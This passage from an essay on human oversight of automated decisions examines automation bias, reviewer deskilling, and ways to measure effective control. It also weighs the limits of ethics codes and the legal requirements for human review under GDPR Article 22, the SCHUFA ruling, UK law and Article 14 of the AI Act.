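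Fading attention may be more a sensible use of effort than a weakness. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* uses a simple model of a recruiter who can either accept a machine's assessment of a candidate or check it. A correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, and checking takes effort valued at *C*, which is less than ½. After seeing the machine's signal, the recruiter thinks the candidate is good with probability *P*. If the recruiter goes with the likelier answer without checking, the chance of being wrong is the smaller of *P* and 1 − *P*, so checking is worthwhile only if that chance is greater than *C*.

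If *C* = 0.1, a recruiter who is 80% sure after seeing the machine's output will check, because the 20% risk of error exceeds *C*. A recruiter who is 95% sure will not check, and will be wrong one time in 20. A more precise machine more often leaves recruiters sure enough to skip checking. The accuracy of their decisions can therefore fall as the machine improves, and recover only as it approaches perfection. This result depends on the simplifying assumption that a recruiter who checks always finds the right answer. If checking is unreliable, accuracy falls less when people stop doing it.

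Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick out the candidates who were good at mathematics. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical skills, so the right answers were known. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work with no AI, a perfect AI, or an AI that was right about 85% or about 75% of the time. The recruiters knew the quality of any AI they were given, practised with feedback, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

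Recruiters followed the perfect AI about 85% of the time, the 85% accurate AI about 74% of the time and the 75% accurate AI only about 53% of the time. Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the better AI spent about as long, while those with the weaker AI spent about 10 seconds more. The difference between the two AI groups therefore came mainly from recruiters taking longer with the weaker AI. The number of times they clicked to open parts of an application did not differ significantly.

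The study offers only thin evidence for its better-known claim, that recruiters made worse decisions with the better AI. Recruiters were right about whom to interview 72.3% of the time without AI, about 74.4% with the better AI and about 75.4% with the weaker one. The difference between the last two could easily be chance (*p* = 0.52). The weaker AI had a clearer advantage only on a measure that also counted how confident recruiters were, and even that result was borderline statistically significant.

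Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The instructions for the two groups differed in wording as well as in numbers. They said the better AI had made "a few mistakes" and the weaker one "some mistakes", so it is unclear what the recruiters were reacting to. Collins also points out that the better AI would have scored 85% by itself. The recruiters who used it lost more than ten points by departing from it, so they would have done better on this task by deferring more. The experiment does little to show that an employer should buy a worse AI, but it is decent evidence that people adjust their effort to the quality they expect from a machine.

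### When agreeing is the easier job

The recruiters had a bonus for accuracy and no queue of other work. Office reviewers often have a queue and no such bonus. Suppose a clerk has 400 minutes a day for 40 files. Agreeing with the machine takes five minutes, and overriding it takes 25, because the clerk has to gather evidence and write a justification. The clerk can then override at most ten files a day, however many of the machine's decisions are wrong. If a manager raises the target to 60 files, the maximum falls to five, even though the clerk's formal powers haven't changed.

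Much of the difference in this example comes from the rule that only disagreement needs a reason. Such rules are common and have a good purpose, since unexplained overrides can hide prejudice or favouritism. Under Allegheny County's "mandatory" label, for example, only declining an investigation needed a supervisor's approval. A reviewer who overrides the machine also puts their own name to the result and may be blamed if it goes wrong. An unsure reviewer therefore has several reasons to agree that have nothing to do with the case.

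In extreme cases, reviewers sign off on decisions without examining the case. In many American states, a doctor working for a health insurer must review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported that the insurer Cigna had built a system that let its doctors reject claims without opening the patient's file. According to company documents it cited, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

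Two members of Cigna's health plans sued the company in California, arguing that it had failed to carry out the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require. According to The Hospitalist, Cigna replied that it uses the technology to verify the codes doctors put on their bills. If so, many of the denials may have been correct applications of a simple rule. The 1.2-second review time doesn't show whether they were. But nobody can examine a patient's record in that time, so whatever protection patients had came from the rule and not from the doctor.

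Polish job centres show a less extreme version. Between 2014 and 2019, according to GISWatch, staff interviewed unemployed people at a computer, which scored each entry from 0 to 8 and assigned the person a profile. The profile determined what kinds of help the person could apply for. The interview left little room for what a clerk might learn from conversation. Niklas notes in *Profiling the unemployed* that even the question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 fixed answers. About 65% of the unemployed were given the second profile and 33% the third, whose members were less likely to get help.

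Clerks reportedly almost never changed a computed profile, even though many job centres were dissatisfied with the tool. In an official evaluation described in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% concluded that the system should change. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that policymakers had promoted the tool as "objective", in contrast to the "subjective" assessments of frontline officials. A clerk who changed a profile was therefore offering the kind of judgement that the government had introduced the tool to replace.

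### Skills that go unused

A reviewer who has agreed with the machine for years may no longer be able to disagree. Bainbridge observed that an experienced operator who only monitors a plant gradually becomes an inexperienced one. People build up knowledge by acting and seeing the results, and they find it hard to retrieve if they seldom use it. The operator also loses track of the plant's current state. Operators who ran a process by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who takes over in an emergency has no such time. Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them manually, which the next generation would not have. The most successful systems, where people rarely need to step in, might therefore need the most spending on training.

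The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as they look. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced such a system in late 2021. Once they had the system, the centres used it on some days but not on others.

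The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without it. This fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is large compared with the benefit of using AI, which an analysis of 20 trials put at 8.1 points on average. The fall persisted after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but the number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

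The study compared two periods and was not an experiment, and the patients in the second period were somewhat different. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible (Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025). Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that these doctors had built up over an average of 27 years. They may instead have changed how they searched, perhaps because they had got used to waiting for a mark on the screen.

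A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI and 27.2% after its removal. The less experienced doctors did better with the AI but showed no significant change after its removal. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on another colonoscopy study, also finds the signs reassuring.

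The Polish and Norwegian results conflict less than they seem to. The statistical uncertainty in the Norwegian trial does not rule out a fall of about five points among the experienced doctors. Those doctors also gained no measurable benefit from the AI while they used it, so they may never have relied on it. The Polish doctors were also still using AI on some days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Loss of skill is a real possibility for reviewers, but the evidence for it is so far weaker than the evidence that a wrong suggestion misleads them when they see it.

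### The control problem

The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues call these difficulties "the control problem", meaning the tendency of a person supervising a reliable machine to become complacent, rely on it too much or doubt their own judgement. They divide Bainbridge's ironies into four parts: the machine may be too fast or complex for the person to follow, the person's attention runs out, they come to assume that the machine is right, and their skills go out of date. Zerilli and colleagues concentrate on the third, the change in attitude.

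Drawing on decades of research in aviation, shipping, driving and industry, Zerilli and colleagues claim that the problem affects experts as much as novices and largely resists training. Explicit warnings about automation bias do not seem to weaken it, and adding a second human monitor can lead each to leave the work to the other. The heart-sound trial fits the claim about experts. The mammogram experiment fits it less well, since very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as beginners, so it is safer to say only that experts are not immune. Zerilli and colleagues also cite a possible exception to the claim about training, an experiment in which people showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their accuracy, but add that the evidence is not conclusive.

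Zerilli and colleagues conclude that nobody can remove reviewers' tendency to become complacent, and that organisations should choose their systems with it in mind. A visibly poor tool causes little complacency, because people stay alert, and it may still be useful as a second opinion. A nearly perfect system makes so few errors that complacency hardly matters. The dangerous systems are those in between, which people trust even though the output still needs checking. For high-stakes decisions, the researchers would therefore generally rule out a system unless it is significantly better than a human at that particular task. They also favour splitting a decision so that person and machine each handle the parts they do best.

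Deferring to a machine that is more accurate than people is a useful rule, but such a machine may still not be accurate enough to run without review. If a machine is right 90% of the time on a task where people manage 80%, deferring to it improves on the old results but still leaves 100 errors in 1,000 cases. A reviewer who defers will give little protection against those errors or against a sudden fault. An organisation that accepts the rule should therefore ask whether it would be content to run the system with no reviewer at all. If it would not, adding a reviewer who mostly agrees with the machine does not make the system acceptable.

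The heart-sound trial also suggests that an unreliable system doesn't always keep people alert. Participants had read that the system was right 96% of the time, and they kept deferring to it even though it was right half the time or less. Dell'Acqua's recruiters, by contrast, knew that their weaker AI was right only about 75% of the time, and they checked it more. People seem to respond to a machine's reputation at least as much as to its actual performance, so a system that used to be good but has broken down may be the most dangerous kind.

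### How to measure effective control

Organisations often report how many of the machine's decisions their reviewers override. A low rate alone doesn't establish whether reviewers are checking the decisions properly. If they change 0.5% of decisions, they may be approving nearly everything unread, or they may be catching every error of a machine that is right 99.5% of the time. Reviewers may also influence the result before the machine produces it. If a job-centre clerk chose the interview answers that led to the profile they wanted, the records would contain no override.

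A better measure is how often the final decision follows the reviewer's judgment when the reviewer and the machine disagree. This requires recording what the reviewer thought before seeing the machine's answer, at least for a sample of cases, and having a way to find out later who was right. Suppose three reviewers each judge 1,000 cases this way, and each disagrees with the machine in 100. Each reviewer is right in 40 of those disagreements, and the machine is right in the other 60.

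| Reviewer | Kept own answer when right (of 40) | Kept own answer when wrong (of 60) | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 | 4% |
| B | 16 | 24 | 4% |
| C | 2 | 3 | 0.5% |

A and B each override the machine in 40 of their 100 disagreements with it. But A gives way only when wrong, while B holds out at the same rate whether right or wrong and adds more errors than they remove. C has almost stopped deciding. The first number in each row, read together with the second, therefore measures effective control. The count should also use the decision that finally took effect, because a reviewer lacks effective control if a supervisor reverses most of their overrides.

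Often nobody finds out whether the reviewer or the machine was right, for example because a refused applicant may go away. The organisation can then test reviewers by adding files with deliberately wrong recommendations to their queue and counting how many they catch. The experiments described above did much the same. The heart-sound participants caught 58% of the errors in the last block, and the mammogram readers correctly rated between 20% and 45% of the wrongly labelled images, depending on experience.

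When reviewers are tested with planted errors, someone has to stop each wrong decision before it reaches a real claimant. The queue must also contain files with correct recommendations, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error. The errors should resemble those the machine really makes, since absurd ones are too easy to spot. A reviewer who catches 12 out of 20 scores 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Narrowing this range to about ten points either way takes around 100 planted errors.

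Planting errors to test reviewers also changes how they work. Zerilli and colleagues think the practice is promising because reviewers who expect mistakes pay more attention. Bainbridge thought it was a mistake to make a computer fail more often on purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. Reviewers who know that someone is planting errors will probably be more alert than those who meet a real one once every few days, so their score is best treated as an upper limit on how well reviewers catch real errors.

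## What ethical appeals achieve and why they fall short

Exhortatory ethics is ethical guidance that urges people to act well without changing the conditions under which they act. For example, a manager might tell benefits clerks to stay critical of a risk score but leave their daily target and their screens unchanged. Such advice costs almost nothing, whereas planting errors in a reviewer's queue takes work and giving reviewers more time costs money.

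Governments, companies and professional bodies also make ethical appeals. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, reports that at least 84 public and private initiatives had published ethical principles for AI. One of them, an expert group of the European Commission, called for human-centric AI that respects human autonomy, prevents harm, and is fair and explicable. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) notes that many organisations also promise to keep AI under human direction and control. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of the largest professional associations in computing, has had a code of ethics since 1972.

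Ethical principles can be backed by penalties. For example, a professional body may be able to revoke the licence of a member who breaks its code. The criticism of ethical appeals applies to those without such penalties.

### Innerarity's case against pauses and codes

Innerarity (2025), in *Una teoría crítica de la inteligencia artificial*, considers three responses to the growing delegation of decisions to machines: pausing the technology, applying ethical codes to it, and criticising it politically. He finds both pauses and codes insufficient.

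In 2023, scientists and technology executives signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development. Innerarity suspects that six months was both too long and too short. Binding rules take years to agree, as the EU's AI Act showed, and he thinks it naive to expect every programmer to stop work in the meantime. He doubts that six months would be enough to deal with a danger as grave as the signatories believed. Developers might also carry on in secret, and nobody had said how to separate the research that should stop from work that could help patients. He grants that the letter drew attention to a serious problem but thinks it exaggerated what AI could do, though his other objections don't depend on that. In an office that already scores claims by machine, a pause in developing new models would also leave the old one running and the reviewer's job unchanged.

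Innerarity thinks a pause would slow technology too much, but that ethics slows it too little. He first notes that more and more institutions issue ethics codes, but the codes are alike and contain fewer and fewer new proposals. The most emphatic calls to humanise technology, he argues, add least to anyone's understanding of it. Mittelstadt also reports that many initiatives settled on principles close to the four classic ones of medical ethics. Agreement is useful because a shared standard is easier to teach and enforce than 84 different ones, but people can agree on a word and still disagree about what to do. For example, the Universal Credit model flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, yet staff were no more likely to reject flagged non-UK nationals than flagged UK nationals. Two officials could both sign a code that calls for fairness and respond differently to these results.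 One who thinks fairness means equal flagging rates would change the model, while one who thinks it means flags should be equally reliable for both groups could leave it alone.

The codes also assume that a technology does good or harm depending on how people use it, so they urge people to use it well. Innerarity objects that this changes nothing, because it ignores how the technology shapes what people do with it. His objection differs from the usual complaint about ethics washing, in which companies advertise their ethics so that they can carry on as before. He sees ethics washing as part of the same problem, because it too relies on the idea of good use. The experiments on automation bias support his claim that technology shapes what people do. Wrong suggestions influenced the judgement of radiologists reading mammograms, and there is no sign that those who misread them had bad intentions.

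Innerarity mainly objects that the codes don't cover how automation changes the conditions of deciding. He is concerned more with democracy than with office work. In his example, a search engine that is transparent and doesn't discriminate would satisfy the usual ethical criteria, but a private company would still control much of the public's access to information. He is criticising codes of conduct, not all of ethics, and he thinks that treating politics as merely applied ethics loses a separate way of judging technology. These points are a response to the possible objection that the company's power is itself an ethical matter, which a better code would cover.

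He concludes that criticism should examine which structures allow people to act well and which prevent it. In a benefits office, this would mean asking what reviewers can see, how long they have and what happens to them when they disagree with the machine, before asking whether they are conscientious. In UOC's *Common sense is the great difference between human and artificial intelligence*, he proposes explicit and even political human intervention throughout a system's life.

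This argument is conceptual, and Innerarity doesn't measure what any code achieves. He accepts that technology needs a reference to values. His premises make it likely that appeals will fail where conditions work against them, but they don't show how often that happens.

### Principles without methods or penalties

Mittelstadt gives a more practical explanation by comparing AI development with medicine, where principles have had real influence. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. Developers in private companies owe their main duty to shareholders, and the people their systems assess are often not customers. Medicine also has centuries of argument about what makes a good doctor, whereas AI developers come from many disciplines with different habits.

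Doctors also rarely apply a principle such as autonomy directly. They follow hospital policies that already take it into account, and ethics committees, licensing boards and courts deal with the hard cases. AI development had no proven method for turning principles into practice. If a benefits agency commits to keeping people in control, somebody still has to decide that reviewers must be able to reverse the machine's decision, and then that they need the original documents and 25 minutes for a disputed file. Mittelstadt argues that each of these steps needs its own justification. Everyone may accept the principle and still disagree about the 25 minutes, because the agency has to pay for that time.

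Enforcement was weak too. The ACM can expel a member who breaks its code, but in most countries developers don't need a licence, so an expelled member can keep working. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) which found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour at work. Codes had an effect only when organisations made them part of their culture and actively enforced them.

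Mittelstadt also finds it hard to dismiss the charge that many initiatives, especially those sponsored by industry, are virtue signalling meant to delay regulation. A company's public commitment gives legislators a reason to wait, and the company gives up nothing by signing if nobody can enforce the commitment.

### When the job prevents the duty

In moral philosophy, "ought implies can" is the principle that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. The clerk described earlier had a target of 60 files a day, which left time for at most five overrides. If the machine gets eight of those files wrong, the clerk cannot follow an instruction to correct every error.

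*Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) collects real cases of this kind. Drivers of partly automated cars need about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control, which is too long in most emergencies. EU border guards have an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. Facebook's content moderators typically had a few seconds for each item. Wagner calls a system "quasi-automation" when a person merely rubber-stamps an otherwise fully automatic decision.

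The principle excuses less than it may seem to. The clerk could spend the 25 minutes that an override takes on any single file and miss the target, so correcting that error is possible. It is reasonable to ask people to accept some hardship for a claimant's sake, but the clerk would have to accept it every day, and a claimant's rent would depend on whether their clerk was willing. Mittelstadt calls it unacceptable that people should have to rely on developers' personal convictions to protect their vital interests, and the same is true of reviewers' convictions. When the clerk can't fulfil the duty, it passes to the managers who set the target, because they can change it.

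### Who gets the blame

An instruction that nobody can follow may still affect who is blamed when something goes wrong. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examined several high-profile accidents involving automated systems, along with the media coverage. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where responsibility falls on a person who had only limited control over the system. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but as EPIC, an ethnographers' organisation, explains, the moral version protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator. The Navy's homicide charge against the captain of the *John S. McCain* is arguably an example.

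Wagner describes a similar risk for police who search air passengers whom software has flagged using booking records and social media. Officers are formally free to ignore a match, but Wagner thinks they are very unlikely to, partly because the police also use each search to test the software. An officer is personally liable for a mistaken search, but no comparable rules apply to the developers. Wagner relies partly on conversations with people who know the work, so the example is better evidence of how blame can fall on officers than of how often this happens.

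Elish's and Wagner's arguments apply to ethical appeals, although neither writer is mainly concerned with them. If an organisation tells reviewers to verify every recommendation but gives them no time to do it, any reviewer who misses an error has broken a rule. Such an instruction can leave the reviewer worse off than no instruction, because the organisation can point to the broken rule and may never have to explain the workload.

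Wagner suggests seven signs of quasi-automation: the person lacks adequate time, qualifications, support, information or authority, has to adapt to the system, or carries heavy liability if it fails. Wagner treats rare disagreement with the machine as a sign of too little authority, but a low override rate alone doesn't establish that. Wagner points to the "just culture" in EU aviation rules as a better model for liability. It protects front-line staff from punishment for decisions in keeping with their training and experience, but not for gross negligence or wilful violations.

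### A code of ethics tested on developers

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 ethical dilemmas, most of them based on questions from an online forum for programmers. Participants had to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text.

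The code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers in any dilemma. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran more cleanly when their software detected an official test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code said they would write such software, as did 21 of the 56 who did not see it.

The control group also heard about ethical standards, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a vague appeal rather than with no appeal at all. It measured intentions and included no penalty for breaking the code. With between 29 and 56 people in each group, it could have missed modest effects. Research in other fields is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies of simulated decisions in which people made fewer unethical choices when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect.

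Knowing about the real scandal may have mattered more. None of the 19 students who mentioned it said they would write the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The researchers didn't assign this knowledge at random, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways. But people might well learn more from a case with known victims and billions in costs than from a principle.

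### Telling people to check, and making them answer for the result

Unlike developers, reviewers have to resist a recommendation that is already on the screen. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a direct test of telling people to check. In the study, 144 students worked alone or in pairs on simulated flights. The person flying used a joystick to track a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and a computer aid announced when something needed a response. Participants knew that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid gave six wrong instructions and missed six events.

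| What participants heard in training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid | 3.84 |
| They must check the aid | 3.31 |
| They must check it, and people tend to rely on such aids too much | 2.59 |

Neither the order to check nor the word "Verify" next to each instruction had a statistically significant effect. Explaining the bias did reduce how often participants followed wrong instructions, which suggests that warnings can help. But participants who had heard the explanation still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, and they were no better at noticing events that the aid had missed.

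*Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested accountability instead. Participants who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than those who did not. As with an appeal, the researchers only told people something, but accountable participants expected others to judge how well they did. An order to verify is easy to ignore if nobody will ask about it. The two studies did not compare the methods directly, so they don't establish how much better accountability works.

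Dell'Acqua's model of the recruiter helps to explain why this result supports changed incentives more than appeals. The model fixed the value of a correct decision at 1. If that value can change, and is called *V*, checking is worthwhile when

*qV* > *C*

where *q* is the chance of being wrong without checking and *C* is still the effort of checking. The recruiter who was 95% sure and did not check (*q* = 0.05, *C* = 0.1) would start checking if accountability raised *V* above 2, or if better access to the evidence cut *C* below 0.05. An appeal can also raise *V*, but only for people who take it to heart, and it leaves *C* as it was.

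Accountability works only if people have a way to check. The simulator's participants had accurate gauges, but a border guard with 12 seconds has no time to check, so more accountability would mainly add fear. This also resolves an apparent conflict with Wagner, who treats heavy liability as a warning sign. It is one when the person lacks the time or information to avoid the mistake.

The finding may not carry over to experts. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots and found that accountability imposed by the experimenters made no significant difference. Pilots already answer for their passengers' lives, so the experimenters' demand may have added little. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this pattern only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel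 accountable.

What people have to answer for also matters. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* reports on a ten-month tournament with more than a thousand forecasters. Accountability for getting the answer right improved accuracy more than accountability for thinking in the right way, although people who answered for their thinking shared knowledge more effectively. An office can hold reviewers to account for being right only if it finds out who was right, and it often doesn't when it refuses a claim. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of managerial decisions, found that accountability made people more confident in their predictions whether or not the predictions were accurate. A reviewer who gains only confidence may override the machine more often without getting better at choosing when to.

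### What principles can still do

Principles can also guide law, an effect that an experiment on individual choices can't detect. Mittelstadt accepts that a principled approach would have succeeded if it led to regulation with clear duties towards the people affected. The EU has since passed the AI Act, whose preamble refers to the Commission expert group's guidelines. This partly meets Mittelstadt's test. It also means that the charge that codes serve only to prevent regulation is too strong, although they may still have delayed it. In medicine, principles and law often developed together after a scandal. The United States passed its National Research Act in 1974 in response to abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, and the Belmont Report set out the principles four years later.

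Principles can also help employees refuse to build or approve something, because citing a code puts them in a stronger position than a private objection alone. Mittelstadt takes some hope from staff protests at Google over a Pentagon contract, which the company decided in 2018 not to renew. But he also warns that people who put the public before their company often suffer serious personal consequences. At Volkswagen, software engineers raised objections to the emissions software with managers but did not go to the authorities, and the cheating continued. A code makes it easier to object, but a reviewer or engineer also needs protection from retaliation and someone with the power to act on the objection.

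Over a longer period, principles may shape a profession. Doctors learn them in training, among colleagues who expect them to matter, which is very different from reading a code before a questionnaire. The findings on pilots who felt accountable give this some support, though they show only a correlation. Murphy-Hill, one of the researchers who found no effect of the ACM code, still called it "admirable" to keep the code robust and up to date, according to NC State (2018).

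Principles can also give auditors something to test. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* accepts that principles are vague and provide little accountability, but proposes using them as a "North Star" for internal audits before a system goes into use. For instance, an agency that promises human control could make it a condition of launch by planting errors in a trial and requiring reviewers to catch a set share of them.

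Innerarity's criticism is therefore strongest against appeals to people who review single cases. They have the least power over their working conditions, and simply ordering people to check did not measurably help in Skitka's simulator. The criticism is weaker against appeals to managers, buyers and legislators, who can change those conditions if persuaded. But people with power may not respond to an appeal either. The developers in McNamara's experiment imagined themselves in charge of the software, and about two in five of the professionals would still have written the program that cheats the test.

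## What the law requires of human reviewers

A company can ignore a code of ethics it has signed, but if it breaks a law it may have to pay a fine or undo a decision. Some laws restrict which decisions can be fully automated, which gives organisations a reason to add a human reviewer. Others set out what the reviewer must be able to do.

### Article 22 and the token reviewer

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

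An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

If a clerk takes part in the decision, however, it may no longer be "solely" automated, and Article 22 doesn't apply. Green (2022) points out in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that, read literally, the rule doesn't cover decisions with even nominal human involvement. It can therefore encourage organisations to employ someone to rubber-stamp the machine's output. EU data-protection authorities tried to close this gap in 2018 with guidance that oversight must be more than "a token gesture".

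It is often unclear whether a reviewer is merely rubber-stamping a system's output. In 2017 police in Durham, England, began using HART, a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. EDPS uses this case to illustrate that automated decision-making can take place even when a human supervises the system. It proposes that if staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is deciding by itself and supervise it accordingly. EDPS offers this as practical advice, not as a reading of the law, but the EU's highest court has reached a similar result for credit scores.

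### When a score is already the decision

The case began when a lender refused a loan to a German woman, named in the judgment only as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the underlying data. The agency told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but called the details a trade secret. It added that its business partners, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

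In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when the score plays a "determining role" in whether a bank lends. Article 22 covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The effects were significant because, as the German court had found, banks almost always refused applicants whose scores were too low. On this view, the decision had already been made before any bank clerk opened the file, so the clerk's involvement could not take it outside Article 22.

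The Court's main practical concern was a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, which would have decided nothing. She could not get one from the bank either, because banks generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

This reasoning, like the idea of effective control, depends on what happens to applicants rather than on who holds formal power. The banks almost always agreed with the scores, but a low override rate doesn't establish that their clerks failed to check anything. This hardly matters for Article 22, because people have the right whether or not the score is accurate. But the judgment's reach does depend on the facts. As Verfassungsblog points out, the score counted as a decision because of the finding about the banks' behaviour. A lender that gives the same score much less weight might therefore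 fall outside the rule, and the Court didn't specify a percentage at which a score starts to play a determining role.

A later ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, dealt with what a person can find out about an automated decision. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, a woman was refused a mobile phone contract because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk, and the company that produced the assessment relied on trade secrecy. The Court held that she had a right to all relevant information about the procedure and principles by which the automated system had used her data. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores* reports that the Court tied this right to the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. In practice, an applicant who doesn't know which data counted against them can't tell a reviewer what to check.

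The GDPR may change. In October 2026, EU governments agreed a position on simplifying the data-protection rules, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). This position doesn't alter the law in force, but White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that it opens the way to negotiations between the EU institutions.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in the United Kingdom

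The United Kingdom has rewritten Article 22 of the version of the GDPR it kept after leaving the EU, and the new rules have applied since 5 February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. Organisations may now make many more significant decisions by machine, although limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

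The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of personal traits. A minister can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, specifying which kinds of involvement do or don't count. The same Act uses a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions don't count as "entirely automated" if the process includes "an opportunity" for a human to accept, reject or influence the decision, even if the official signs every file without reading it.

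In its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data-protection regulator, explains what counts as meaningful human involvement in a decision. A reviewer should assess the decision while it can still change, consider the relevant data, and have the discretion and authority to alter the outcome. The reviewer also needs enough training to understand the system's logic and limits. These conditions apply to every decision, so spot checks are not enough. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as meaningful involvement. Organisations should record how the human took part.

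Cigna's doctors, who reportedly rejected claims without opening the files, would fail this test if it applied to them. The DWP employee who examines a flagged benefit advance without seeing its score would probably pass. The department's automatic approvals may well count as solely automated, since the ICO lists approving access to a benefit among decisions with legal effect.

The draft sets conditions for the review but no standard for its results. The American bail judges described earlier had authority, discretion and access to information outside the score, yet most did worse than the algorithm. A reviewer can therefore meet or nearly meet the British test and still make decisions worse. The EDPS uses a stricter definition, under which oversight is meaningful only if it improves the quality of decisions. That definition better fits the purpose of oversight, but an organisation can apply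 it only by measuring whether its reviewers improve decisions.

*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by LOTI and Shoosmiths for London's councils, explains that under British law human review determines whether a decision counts as solely automated and is also a compliance task in its own right. If the review is meaningful, the special safeguards for automated decisions no longer apply, although other laws may still require review and transparency. Organisations therefore have a reason to describe their review as meaningful. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

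### Article 14 of the AI Act, duty by duty

The EU's AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in recruitment, credit and public benefits. Article 14 mainly concerns providers, the companies that develop these systems. They must design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers can build in the necessary measures, specify measures for the deployer (the bank or agency that uses the system) to carry out, or do both.

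Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". Some of these require changes to the software or the organisation, but a provider could try to meet others by adding a paragraph to a manual.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What has to change |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | The design, if the screen shows current performance; otherwise only training |
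| Remain aware of automation bias | Mostly instruction |
| Interpret the output correctly | The design, if the system includes tools for this; otherwise only training |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | The design and the overseer's authority |
| Stop the system safely | The design |

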